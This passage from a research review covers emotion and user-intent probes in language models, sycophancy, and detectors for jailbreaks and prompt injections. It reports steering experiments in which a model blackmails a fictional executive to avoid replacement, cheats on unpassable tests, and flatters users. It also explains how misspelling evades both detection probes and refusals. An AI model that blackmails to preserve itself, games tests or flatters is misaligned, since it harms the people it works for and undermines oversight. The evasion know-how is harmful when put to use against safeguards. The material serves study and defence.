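The researchers then let the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over them. These averages correlated strongly with the readings at the colon (r = 0.87) and less strongly with those at the user's full stop (r = 0.59). The full stop and colon readings had a correlation of only 0.11 with each other. These three figures are only just arithmetically compatible, so they may cover different sets of emotions. The eight messages were chosen for their contrast, so they can't show how far the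 full stop and colon readings diverge in ordinary use, where their correlation is presumably higher. It makes sense that the colon readings predict the reply better, because by then the model is about to write it and needs a description of the user's mood less.

Results from Zhang and Zhong suggest that the emotion of a reply often differs from the user's, at least for negative emotions. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer messages without instructions about tone, and a larger model judged the emotion of each reply. The replies were joyful for 81% of the joyful messages, but angry for only 18% of the angry ones.

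This makes token position more important for emotion than for the traits on the TalkTuner dashboard. A user's age is the same throughout a conversation, so a probe at a badly chosen position is less accurate but still reads the user's age. With emotion, moving the probe by a few tokens can make it read the tone of the coming reply instead of the user's emotion.

### Present speaker and other speaker

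The model must still have access to the user's emotion while it writes the reply, or it couldn't respond to that emotion. To find where this information is, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a person and an AI assistant and randomly assigned each speaker an emotion, pairing, for example, an excited person with a melancholy assistant. Because the two emotions varied independently, the researchers could compute four directions for each emotion, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was.

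The four directions fell into two pairs. The direction for the user's emotion on the user's turns closely matched the one for the assistant's emotion on the assistant's turns, and both describe the emotion of whoever is speaking. The other two directions, which describe the emotion of whoever is not speaking, also matched each other. Present-speaker and other-speaker directions for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal, so a probe along one measures almost none of what lies along the other.

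| Where the probe reads | Present-speaker direction | Other-speaker direction |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | User's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
| Assistant's reply | Assistant's emotion | User's emotion |

When Sofroniew and colleagues replaced the user and assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they found nearly the same directions, so neither direction is specific to the user or the assistant. The model seems to have one general way of keeping track of speakers, which it also uses in its own conversations. They think it learned this from human writing before it was trained as an assistant, though they can't rule out a separate representation for the assistant that their method missed.

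The vectors computed from stories are closer to the present-speaker directions than to the other-speaker directions, so a developer who wants to follow the user's emotion during a long reply from the assistant would need the other-speaker directions. These also seem to contain some information about how the present speaker might react. A "sad" reading from them could therefore be partly the user's sadness and partly the assistant's response to it.

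### The search for a lasting emotional state

The story vectors track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and their readings can change from phrase to phrase. People who get terrible news, by contrast, stay sad while they read a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a probe that would read a speaker's underlying emotion at every token, even when it wasn't relevant.

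They generated dialogues of five kinds, each with an opening description of a character's emotional state, and trained a single logistic regression probe on all of them to choose among 15 emotions. On dialogues held back for testing, where guessing would be right about 7% of the time, it scored as follows:

| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 0.71 |
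| Hides the emotion | 0.76 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.39 |
| Writes a story | 0.76 |
| Discusses other people | 0.83 |

The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. It did far better than chance even in the neutral conversations, where the wording should reveal least. But on a large collection of natural documents it responded only weakly, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. Many probing studies test only on held-out data from the same source, a test this probe would have passed.

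Despite this failure, the model may still have a lasting record of a speaker's emotion that only a nonlinear probe can read. The record may also not be present at every token, because attention lets the model retrieve the emotion from earlier text when it becomes relevant. In one of the researchers' tests, a text introduced two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them. At that reference, the person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low.

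Zhang and Zhong seem at first to have found what the Anthropic team could not. They had Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B write replies of up to 512 tokens, and trained a probe to recover the emotion of the user's opening message from a single activation in the reply. The probe could still detect that emotion hundreds of tokens later, in tests that went up to 400 tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded much sooner.

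Both results can hold, because Zhang and Zhong set their probe an easier task. It had a hidden layer and received the token's position, so it could use different patterns early and late in the reply. The Anthropic team wanted one direction per emotion that worked everywhere. Zhang and Zhong also tested on messages from the same collection as their training data, a kind of test on which the Anthropic probe did well too. They did not report a test on unrelated text, where the Anthropic probe failed.

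The reply itself can also reveal the opening emotion. An assistant that spends 200 tokens calming somebody down is probably replying to an angry message, and a probe could detect this from the current sentence. Zhang and Zhong report no comparison with a classifier given only the reply's text, so it is unclear how much the activations add. Their result shows that the opening tone stays decodable, but this could happen without the model maintaining an emotional state, either the user's or its own.

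### What steering changed

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Sonnet 4.5 with the emotion vectors to find out whether the model uses them. They first measured its preferences by asking it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. From the choices they calculated an Elo score, the type of rating used for chess players, for each activity. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

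The team then added an emotion vector to the activations for half of the activities and left the other half unchanged. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a side rated 212 points higher wins about 77% of the time. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85).

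This is good evidence that the directions can influence the model's choices, but the intervention was strong. The team added a vector half as long as a typical activation, and did so at several layers. They also added it to the activations for the words describing the activity. Adding the "hostile" vector to "format data into tables" may lead the model to represent, and therefore rate, a different activity.

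The blackmail test used much weaker steering, with vectors a twentieth as long as a typical activation. Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, an assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from company emails that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs.

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
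|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The same two vectors also changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Across seven such tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In the paper's printed example, the steered model cheats without any sign of desperation that a reader of the transcript could see. This is the best argument for monitoring activations as well as text.

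The blackmail results have several limits. The team used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released one too often recognises that the scenario is a test and never blackmails in it. The main results also compare emotion vectors with one another, not with random directions of the same size. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, which does rule out the idea that any push towards negative emotion leads to it. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail. Stronger steering reduced it because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and so gave up its leverage, which would look like an improvement if only blackmail were counted.

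Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. When a user claimed that his paintings predicted the future, the model politely disagreed by default, but with "loving" added it encouraged him to think of this as a gift.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that developers could monitor these vectors while a model is in use, and send a conversation for extra checks if "desperate" or "angry" becomes very active. Their examples show why this would be difficult. In one blackmail transcript, the "desperate" reading jumped when Alex read a message from Kyle begging a colleague to keep his secret, so the desperation was Kyle's. It also rose during an ordinary programming session when the model noted how much of its token budget it had used. The "angry" vector was active while the model considered and refused a request to get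 more money out of vulnerable gamblers, as a developer would want it to. A monitor would have to separate the model's own turns from the text the model reads, and developers would need to measure its false-positive rate on ordinary work.

### Removing emotion directions from Qwen2.5

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude because its weights are private. In a study for a November 2026 workshop, Khan and colleagues tested emotion vectors in two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. They asked the narrower question of whether the models use emotion directions when they judge if a text is positive or negative. They computed vectors for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust from 7,417 labelled Reddit comments.

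The vectors contained a lot of information about sentiment. A probe given only a tweet's eight emotion scores could tell positive from negative tweets with 88.66% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger. A probe given the full activation did only about three points better, at 91.70% and 93.46%, and probes on random directions got 53% to 54%.

Removing the directions had a much smaller effect on the models' own answers. The eight vectors span at most seven dimensions because they are computed as contrasts with one another. When the researchers removed all seven, accuracy on tweets fell by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger, while removing seven random dimensions lowered it by less than one point. After they scaled down the emotion removal to match the energy of the random one, the remaining difference, which they call excess loss, was 2.39 points for the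 smaller model and 1.10 for the larger.

On sentences from film reviews, the excess losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for the study's eight comparisons. The 1.10-point result on tweets is borderline, since it is significant under one correction method but not another. The researchers had also looked at the tweet sample before running the final comparison, and they describe both analyses as exploratory.

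The excess losses are small partly because the removal was scaled down for the matching. Judging by the average sizes of the two changes, the scaled-down procedure removed only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger. Full removal does more damage, but without a control of equal size, it is unclear how much of that damage is specific to emotion. The true importance of the directions could lie anywhere between the scaled-down and full-removal figures.

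Some of the effect may come from general sentiment rather than specific emotions. Khan and colleagues also computed a sentiment direction, the difference between the averages for positive and negative texts. On tweets, between 57% and 59% of that direction (measured by squared length) lay within the space spanned by the unadjusted emotion vectors, compared with about 1% or less for a random space. Removing the emotion vectors therefore also removes much of the model's representation of positive and negative sentiment. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the main difference among their 171 vectors was between pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

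Steering the Qwen models gave similarly mixed results. The researchers combined the eight vectors into a single direction from negative to positive emotion. After they removed the components found in neutral text, this direction shifted the models' answers more than any of 50 random directions did. Before that, it shifted them less than the most effective random direction.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether emotion scores could help correct a model's mistakes. They trained a classifier on the eight scores and the model's own answer, measured as the difference in log-probability between "positive" and "negative". For the smaller model on tweets, this improved accuracy from 85.88% to 92.14%. Most of the benefit disappeared when they applied the classifiers, without retraining, to 20,000 Amazon reviews. There, classifiers with the emotion scores ranged from 0.30 points less accurate to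 1.58 points more accurate than those that used only the model's answer, depending on the model and the training data.

### Emotion directions across languages

The stories, tweets and reviews in these experiments were in English, but chatbot users write in many languages. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tested whether emotion directions carry over between languages. They computed directions from neutral English-style sentences that a language model had rewritten to express different emotions, then compared these with directions computed from eight collections of human writing. The collections included English news headlines, Spanish tweets, Italian YouTube comments, Hindi short stories, French texts for children and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

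The directions were very similar, with an average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for orthogonal ones) between 0.83 and 0.94 across versions of three open model families, LLaMA 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral. English did slightly better than the other languages in some models and slightly worse in others. Reichman and colleagues also trained a small module to shift LLaMA's activations towards a chosen emotion, so that the model would name that emotion when asked for the emotion of a text. With the module, the model did so 83% of the time in English, up from 9%, and 84% in the other languages, up from 8%.

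Linear probes were much less reliable at reading the emotion of individual texts. On the human-written collections, they averaged only 39% to 47% accuracy, which is above chance with this many emotions to choose from but still wrong more often than right. The two findings are compatible because each direction is an average over many texts, which cancels out the peculiarities of single texts. A user's message is a single text, so a company could find nearly the same "sad" direction in Hindi and in English and still misread most of the people who write to its chatbot in either language.

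## Assumptions that a user wants reassurance

Correctly identifying a user's emotion does not establish what the user wants from the reply. Someone who writes in distress about a quarrel with a friend may want comfort or an honest opinion about who was at fault. Chatbots tend to take the user's side, which researchers call social sycophancy to distinguish it from agreeing with a user's factual mistakes. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models affirmed users' actions 49% to 51% more often than people did.

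In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are sycophantic because they treat users as seeking reassurance when many want information. They call a model's representation of what the user wants an "assumption", but note that this is shorthand and doesn't imply cognitive abilities. They first asked models to state these assumptions in words. Then they trained linear probes to predict the stated assumptions from activations, much as the TalkTuner team had done for demographic traits.

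### Asking for the assumptions in words

In the open-ended version, a prompt told the model to list three possible "mental models" of the user, give each a probability, and then write its reply. One user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets. GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 to the user being annoyed by excessive rules, 0.3 to the user suspecting they were in the wrong but wanting reassurance, and 0.2 to the user rebelling against social norms.

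The researchers did this for 500 prompts from each of six datasets. One dataset came from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people describe a conflict and ask for a verdict. The researchers used only posts whose writers were in the wrong. The phrase "seeking validation" appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's outputs on these posts and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Across the three datasets of personal dilemmas, the word "validation" appeared in an average of 26% of the assumptions, compared with 2% for ordinary chatbot conversations.

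Phrase counts are hard to use as training labels, so Cheng and colleagues also had the models score nine fixed assumptions from 0 to 1. Five come from a psychological taxonomy of social support, and the researchers added four that they expected to affect sycophancy. The table gives the average scores for the forum posts and plain trivia questions.

| Assumption about the user | Expected effect on sycophancy | Forum posts | Trivia |
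|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks validation | Raises | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Is right | Raises | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knows more about the situation than the model | Raises | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Seeks emotional support | Raises | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Seeks companionship | Raises | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Seeks belonging | Raises | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Seeks objectivity | Lowers | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Seeks information and guidance | Lowers | 0.76 | 0.92 |
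| Seeks practical help | Lowers | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The scores differ between the two kinds of question as one would hope. But in the forum posts, information and guidance scores highest, slightly above validation. The models described the posters as wanting both, which is reasonable for people asking strangers to judge their behaviour.

To check the assumptions against human judgement, the researchers showed annotators the assumptions a model had ranked first, fifth and tenth for the same message. Annotators picked the best of the three and rated its accuracy out of 5. The average rating was 4.3 for GPT-4o and 3.7 for both Gemini and Llama-3.3-70B. These averages are slightly inflated because annotators rated only the assumption they preferred. For every model, annotators chose the top-ranked assumption more than 40% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, but the difference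 was significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini.

Three other annotators scored 90 messages on the nine dimensions. The three strongest models' scores agreed with theirs at an average AUROC of about 0.72. Agreement was high for emotional support (0.90 to 0.92) and weak for objectivity-seeking (0.60 to 0.69). For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, agreement on validation-seeking was close to chance (0.53). All these annotators were judging strangers' messages, and nobody asked the people who wrote them what they wanted.

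Asking a model to score its assumptions can also change its reply. When models stated their scores before replying, they were sometimes more sycophantic than when they answered the same messages directly. A developer who wants to log a model's assumptions would do better to ask for them in a separate call.

### Probes trained on statements

The probes predict a score between 0 and 1 from activations averaged over the user's prompt. For Llama-3.3-70B, the predictions accounted for 64% of the variation in the stated scores on average, and for 91% for emotional support. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 50%. Part of this could come from distinguishing between datasets, such as an advice column and a trivia quiz, so the researchers also measured AUROC within each dataset and averaged the results. The average was 0.81 to 0.85 for the larger model and 0.72 to 0.81 for the smaller, depending on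 which model had supplied the labels. This test was made easier by including only scores above 0.7 or below 0.3. Probes trained on a single advice dataset did slightly worse on the others but still worked.

A probe's accuracy here means agreement with a model's self-report, often from a different model than the one probed. GPT-4o and Gemini are closed, so the team couldn't probe them, but it used their stated scores as labels for the Llama models' activations. Only 18 of the 63 probes predict what the probed model itself stated. The other 45 predict what a different model stated, such as Gemini's stated assessment of a user, from Llama's activations.

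This would be a serious flaw if the aim were to find a belief peculiar to each model. Llama-3.1-8B's activations predicted the larger Llama's statements better than its own (0.81 against 0.72). Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the small model's statements, which is plausible given how badly they matched the annotators' scores. The result also suggests that the probes pick up features of the message that any capable model would use to guess what the writer wants. Those features may be superficial. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* reports that wording alone can change how sycophantic a model is, and the probe study itself warns that its directions may capture correlated features of language.

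The researchers also appended a sentence such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support", or its negation, to 300 prompts. All but two of the probes gave significantly higher readings for the positive version. These probes therefore respond to an explicit instruction about the user, but real users seldom state their wishes so plainly.

### Steering away from reassurance

Cheng and colleagues then steered the Llama models along the probes' directions. A language model rated each reply from 1 to 5 on three scales adapted from ELEPHANT, a benchmark for social sycophancy. The scales measure how emotionally affirming a reply is (validation), how much it hedges its advice (indirectness), and how far it accepts the user's premise (framing).

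The emotional-support direction had the most consistent effect. Stronger steering increased validation with all seven of its probes, with a rank correlation of 1.00. Steering towards "seeks information and guidance" reduced validation with all seven of its probes, and six of them also made the models significantly less accepting of the user's premise. Other directions had less consistent effects. Steering towards "the user is right" significantly increased validation with only two of seven probes, and steering towards practical help increased it with some probes and reduced it with others.

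A rank correlation of 1.00 means that every increase in steering raised the average rating, but it doesn't show how large the increases were. Cheng and colleagues say the overall difference was small for framing, the scale closest to what most people would mean by sycophancy. Replies score higher on the validation scale for sentences such as "I am sorry to hear this", which an honest adviser might well write before telling someone they were wrong. A lower validation score therefore means a cooler reply, but not necessarily a more truthful one.

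Cheng and colleagues expected that steering a model towards "the user seeks an objective perspective" would make it less sycophantic. Instead, its replies became more indirect, with rank correlations of at least 0.89 for all but one probe, and validation didn't change significantly. On trivia questions, the same steering was associated with the model giving in to users' wrong answers more often. The researchers suggest that less objective replies are more opinionated and so more direct. A model that represents the user as wanting objectivity may lay out both sides and decline to judge, which is little help to someone who has asked whether they were in the wrong.

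Steering did little damage to the replies overall. Scores from a reward model, which is trained to rate the quality of replies, fell by at most about 10% within the range of strengths the team used. Steering along directions trained on sycophancy itself reduced sycophancy by a similar amount, but the reward fell by more than half in the worst case. The researchers conclude that assumptions are an intermediate step towards sycophantic behaviour, which makes them a better place to intervene. The comparison supports this practical advice more than the causal claim, because a direction can do less damage for many reasons, and the team did not test random directions of the same size.

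Steering also may not have changed the assumption itself. The researchers asked the steered models to state their assumptions again. If a direction represented the assumption, steering along it should have shifted the stated score, but it did so significantly for only 17 of the 27 probes in Llama-3.3-70B and 15 of the 36 in Llama-3.1-8B. For the other probes, either the direction didn't represent the assumption it was labeled with, or the stated score came from somewhere else in the model.

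Even if a model does assume that a user wants validation, it may not flatter them, so a high reading for validation-seeking isn't enough to predict a sycophantic reply. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on invented documents about how people use chatbots. One copy was trained on documents claiming that most users want to exploit others. When asked for its assumptions on 300 advice queries, it rated users as more validation-seeking and less objectivity-seeking than the other copies did. On Cheng's account, this should have made it more sycophantic, but it was the least sycophantic on all three scales. Its descriptions of users suggest why. When a user didn't feel like helping their husband negotiate a car repair, the original model described someone who felt unappreciated, while the retrained copy described someone using the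 task "as a tool for emotional leverage".

### What people expect from an AI

Cheng and colleagues argue that models make sycophantic assumptions because they learned from conversations between people, who expect different things from each other than from a machine. They tested this with 50 of the forum posts and 48 pairs of questions they wrote. Each pair asks about the same situation twice, once seeking reassurance ("Does this email sound okay? I'm worried I came off annoying.") and once seeking an assessment. Some annotators judged what kind of support the asker was seeking, while others imagined asking an AI the question and chose the kind of support they would expect.

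| Annotators who chose information over reassurance or comfort | Asker in general | Asking an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions worded to seek reassurance | 6% | 42% |
| Forum posts | 32% | 46% |
| Questions worded to seek information | 80% | 77% |

The first two differences are statistically significant, and the third is not. People expect objective information more often when they ask an AI the same question. But most annotators expected reassurance or comfort from the AI for the first two kinds of question, so a model that assumes users want reassurance there would match the majority's expectation.

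The two groups also answered different questions, since one judged what an asker was *seeking* and the other judged what they themselves would *expect*. A person may want comfort from a chatbot without expecting to get it. A second experiment partly avoids this problem. Annotators scored 90 messages on the nine dimensions, with instructions that differed only in whether they called the text a "message" or a "user message to an AI". They again saw more demand for information and practical help when the recipient was an AI.

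The comparison with the models' own scores is weaker. Cheng and colleagues report that models score the sycophancy-raising assumptions above the sycophancy-lowering ones more often than people's expectations of AI would justify. On the forum posts, the averages in the first table are 0.53 for the raising assumptions and 0.48 for the lowering ones. The second average is lower only because it includes practical help, which hardly anyone would seek from a chatbot after a quarrel. Without practical help, it would be 0.70, higher than the first.

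*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the probe paper, used a cleaner design. In one experiment, 228 people described a situation of their own and rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted much less emotional support and validation from the AI, but valued information equally from both. This supports half of the expectation gap. In a later experiment, however, 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. What people say they want from an AI and what they choose after trying it are therefore different measures of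 a "wish", and a probe's output could match one but not the other.

Two people can send exactly the same words, one hoping for comfort and the other for a verdict. If nothing else in the conversation differs, the activations are the same, so even an accurate probe for the user's intent must give both people the same reading. That reading is wrong about one of them, even if it is stable and easy to decode and steering along it changes the reply. The assumption may also come from something other than the user's message. Kumar's retrained copy attributed negative intent to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models, because of the text about users in general that it was trained on. Cheng and colleagues propose a dashboard like TalkTuner's for these assumptions, which would at least bring in evidence from the user that the activations lack.

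## Probes for malicious intent on unfamiliar data

A malicious-input probe uses a model's activations to classify a request as benign or malicious after the model has processed the request but before it starts to answer. The chatbot's software can then block the request or send it to a slower check. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

"Malicious" covers several kinds of text. In a harmful request, the user openly asks for help with a crime, for example. Jailbreaks wrap such requests in role-play or other tricks to get past the model's refusals. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions meant to override the ones the model should follow, often in an email or web page that the model reads on a user's behalf. Other attackers try to extract secrets, such as a password in the system prompt.

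### Why familiar data give near-perfect scores

Researchers usually build training data for these probes by combining existing datasets, many of which contain only harmful or only harmless requests. AdvBench, for example, contains 520 harmful requests, while Alpaca contains ordinary instructions. A probe trained on both can learn to separate them by phrasing, length or topic instead of intent, and this also works on test examples from the same two datasets.

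In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how well probes for malicious intent work on unfamiliar data, using seven open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families with 4 to 72 billion weights. They trained each probe on the last token's activation in the last layer to separate Alpaca from one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and then tested it on three datasets it had not seen.

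| Test data | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|
| Same datasets as in training | 98.8% to 100% |
| Dolly (harmless, unseen) | 79% to 95% |
| HarmBench (harmful, unseen) | 0% to 31% |
| AdvBench (harmful, unseen) | 0.4% to 43% |

Random guessing would have caught half of the harmful requests. The probe may plausibly have done worse because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench, like Alpaca, consists mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to treat questions as malicious and instructions as benign would label most AdvBench requests benign. The figures may also exaggerate the failure because they depend on a fixed threshold. A probe that gives low scores to all unfamiliar requests can still rank harmful ones above harmless ones.

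Much simpler methods also do well on familiar data. Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short sequences of words, and most were over 95% accurate. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, were 94% to 98% accurate. So a detector can be accurate on familiar data by relying on wording alone, although this doesn't prove that the last-layer probes do the same.

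### Harmless prompts built like harmful ones

To find out what the probes rely on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detected harm should label these cleaned prompts benign, but probes for three of the models flagged between 63% and 92% of them as malicious.

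The researchers then had GPT-4o reword the cleaned versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, keeping the harmless meaning but changing the sentence patterns. The probes now flagged at most 17% of the prompts. This result fits a plot of the activations along their main directions of variation, where cleaned prompts clustered with the malicious originals and unseen datasets formed their own clusters.

This is strong evidence that the probes relied on sentence structure, but the cleaning may have added to the effect. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Language models read misspelled text well, so some cleaned prompts may have produced activations close to those for the harmful originals because the words were similar. Rewording could have removed that similarity as well as the sentence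 pattern.

Although the probes failed, three of the models could recognise harm when asked directly. Wang and colleagues prompted them to say whether a request was safe, and the models were right for at least 96.5% of the requests in each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. This test used the original prompts, not the cleaned ones. A prompted classifier could therefore use information that the probes had missed, at least when the requests were this blunt.

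### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on only one harmful and one harmless dataset, which made shortcuts easy to find. A developer would use many more, and would want to know how the probe will do on requests that resemble none of them. Leave-one-dataset-out testing estimates this. Researchers train the probe on every dataset except one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this until each dataset has had its turn:

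```
score for dataset i = metric(probe trained on all datasets except i, tested on i)
```

Suppose a developer has four datasets of 100 texts each. In an ordinary test, the developer shuffles them together and holds some texts back, so the probe has always seen other texts from the same source. The results might look like this:

| Dataset | Label | Correct, ordinary test | Correct, dataset left out |
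|---|---|---|---|
| Office emails | Benign | 99 | 70 |
| Trivia questions | Benign | 100 | 60 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | Malicious | 99 | 80 |
| Requests for a secret password | Malicious | 98 | 20 |
| Total | | 396 of 400 | 230 of 400 |

The password requests are short questions. When the developer leaves them out of training, the only short questions left are trivia, so the probe labels most password requests benign. The ordinary accuracy of 99% applies only to texts from these four sources.

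*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied the method to 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The ordinary test was five-fold cross-validation, which splits the shuffled texts into five parts and tests on each in turn.

| Model | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
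| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

These drops are much smaller than those in the earlier study, probably partly because the training data was more varied. With Llama-3.1-8B, Wang's two probes caught 15% and 42% of AdvBench, while Fomin's caught 91% without being trained on it. But Fomin's training data included HarmBench, which also contains harmful requests. When he left out both datasets, the share of harmful requests the probe caught fell from 71% to 45%.

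Detection rates also varied widely between datasets, so a developer can't infer from a probe's average how it will do on a new kind of attack. The Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench. It caught 99% of InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none of them.

Fomin looked for the cause in the activations and found that a classifier could use them to identify which dataset a text came from 89% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. He then removed the 16 directions that best identified the datasets. The probe's accuracy on unseen data fell by 1.75 percentage points, compared with 0.02 for removing random directions, and its detection of InjecAgent attacks fell by 34 points. Accuracy should have risen if those directions had only hurt the probe's accuracy,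 so they seem to overlap with the directions that help identify attacks.

Fomin also examined a version of the probe that used sparse-autoencoder features, which break an activation into many components that are meant to be easier to interpret. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 lost more than half their weight when he left out one of the datasets. Deleting those 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, so he doesn't claim that they cause the gap. He tried seven standard remedies in all, including reweighting the data and training the probe's inputs not to reveal which dataset they came from. The best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

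Unseen attacks are hard for other detectors too. At a false-positive rate of 3.7%, Fomin's probe caught 60% of jailbreaks and 53% of indirect injections. LlamaGuard, a text classifier from Meta, caught 29% and 27% at a false-positive rate of 3.0%, though it caught 97% of openly harmful requests, compared with the probe's 65%. Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to act as a classifier, caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on the prompt. The prompt that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless texts. A low score on unseen data is therefore a reason to distrust a probe's advertised accuracy, but not necessarily a reason to replace the probe.

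### Shortcuts that every dataset shares

Holding out a dataset can't expose a shortcut that also works on that dataset. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found such a shortcut in the usual test for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Their agents worked in simulated banking, office, messaging and travel applications. The probe had to detect whether the agent had just read an injection, and the negative examples came from other moments in the same attacked runs. A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, without any activations, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

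The researchers then compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection. Across six open models, a standard probe flagged a median of 80% of these harmless moments. It flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like the attack. Adding both kinds of example to the training data as negatives reduced these rates to 17% and 11%.

In applications that weren't in its training data, the improved probe's false alarm rates stayed low, at 6% and 10%. But it flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe. The threshold explains part of this gap. The improved probe's scores were lower overall in unfamiliar applications, but it was still better than the standard probe at ranking those attacks above harmless moments. A developer would have to set a new threshold for each product.

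### Typing errors

Data can be unfamiliar even without a new kind of attack. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, cite earlier research in which more than 40% of real inputs to language models contained typing or grammatical errors. They trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's last-layer activations at the end of the user's message, using 29 datasets with 168,440 texts. The probe's AUROC was 99.80% on clean text from the same datasets.

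They then added an average of 3.3 small errors to each test message, such as a neighbouring key pressed in the last word, a misplaced capital or a full stop instead of a question mark.

| Measure | Clean text | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 99.80% | 99.25% |
| Attacks caught at 1% false positives | 97.4% | 85.4% |

The share of attacks that the probe missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%, yet the AUROC barely changed. A detector limited to 1% false positives catches only attacks that score above 99% of benign texts. If an attack goes from outscoring 99.9% of benign texts to outscoring 97%, the AUROC falls very little, but the detector now misses the attack. Most scores in the experiment hardly changed, but for the worst-affected 5% of malicious messages, the score fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

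The errors did so much damage because the probe reads an activation near the end of the message. Across three models, a single typo rotated the activation at the altered token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. For comparison, the activations at the end of two different prompts were about 35 degrees apart. The effect faded to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so a typo early in a long message hardly changes the activation the probe reads, while one in the last word changes it substantially. When a message asked for the capital of "Crance", the activation at the reading position rotated by 44 degrees, but the model still answered "Paris".

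Giving the probe a hidden layer didn't help, because it still used the same token. Probes that combine many tokens, using designs from Google's misuse probes for Gemini, lost at most half a point. But when David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, the best of these probes lost about 4 points, and one that averaged evenly over the message lost 17.

The most effective remedy was to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, read the activation at the end of that text, and then discard the text so that the reply stays the same. A probe trained to read there achieved 99.3% detection on clean messages and 98.7% on messages with errors. This was better than training the original probe on misspelled text, which left a gap of 3.7 points.

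Heavy misspelling can also make the model itself less likely to refuse. With errors in every second word, 8% to 20% of the malicious prompts, depending on the model, changed from a refusal to at least partial compliance. An attacker with no technical skill could therefore get past both the probe and the model by misspelling words on purpose.

Even so, unfamiliar datasets hurt the probe's performance far more than typing errors did. David and colleagues repeated the leave-one-dataset-out test and looked at the seven datasets that contain both malicious and benign texts. On clean text, with the threshold reset for each dataset, the original probe caught an average of 39% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The added text raised this to 47%.

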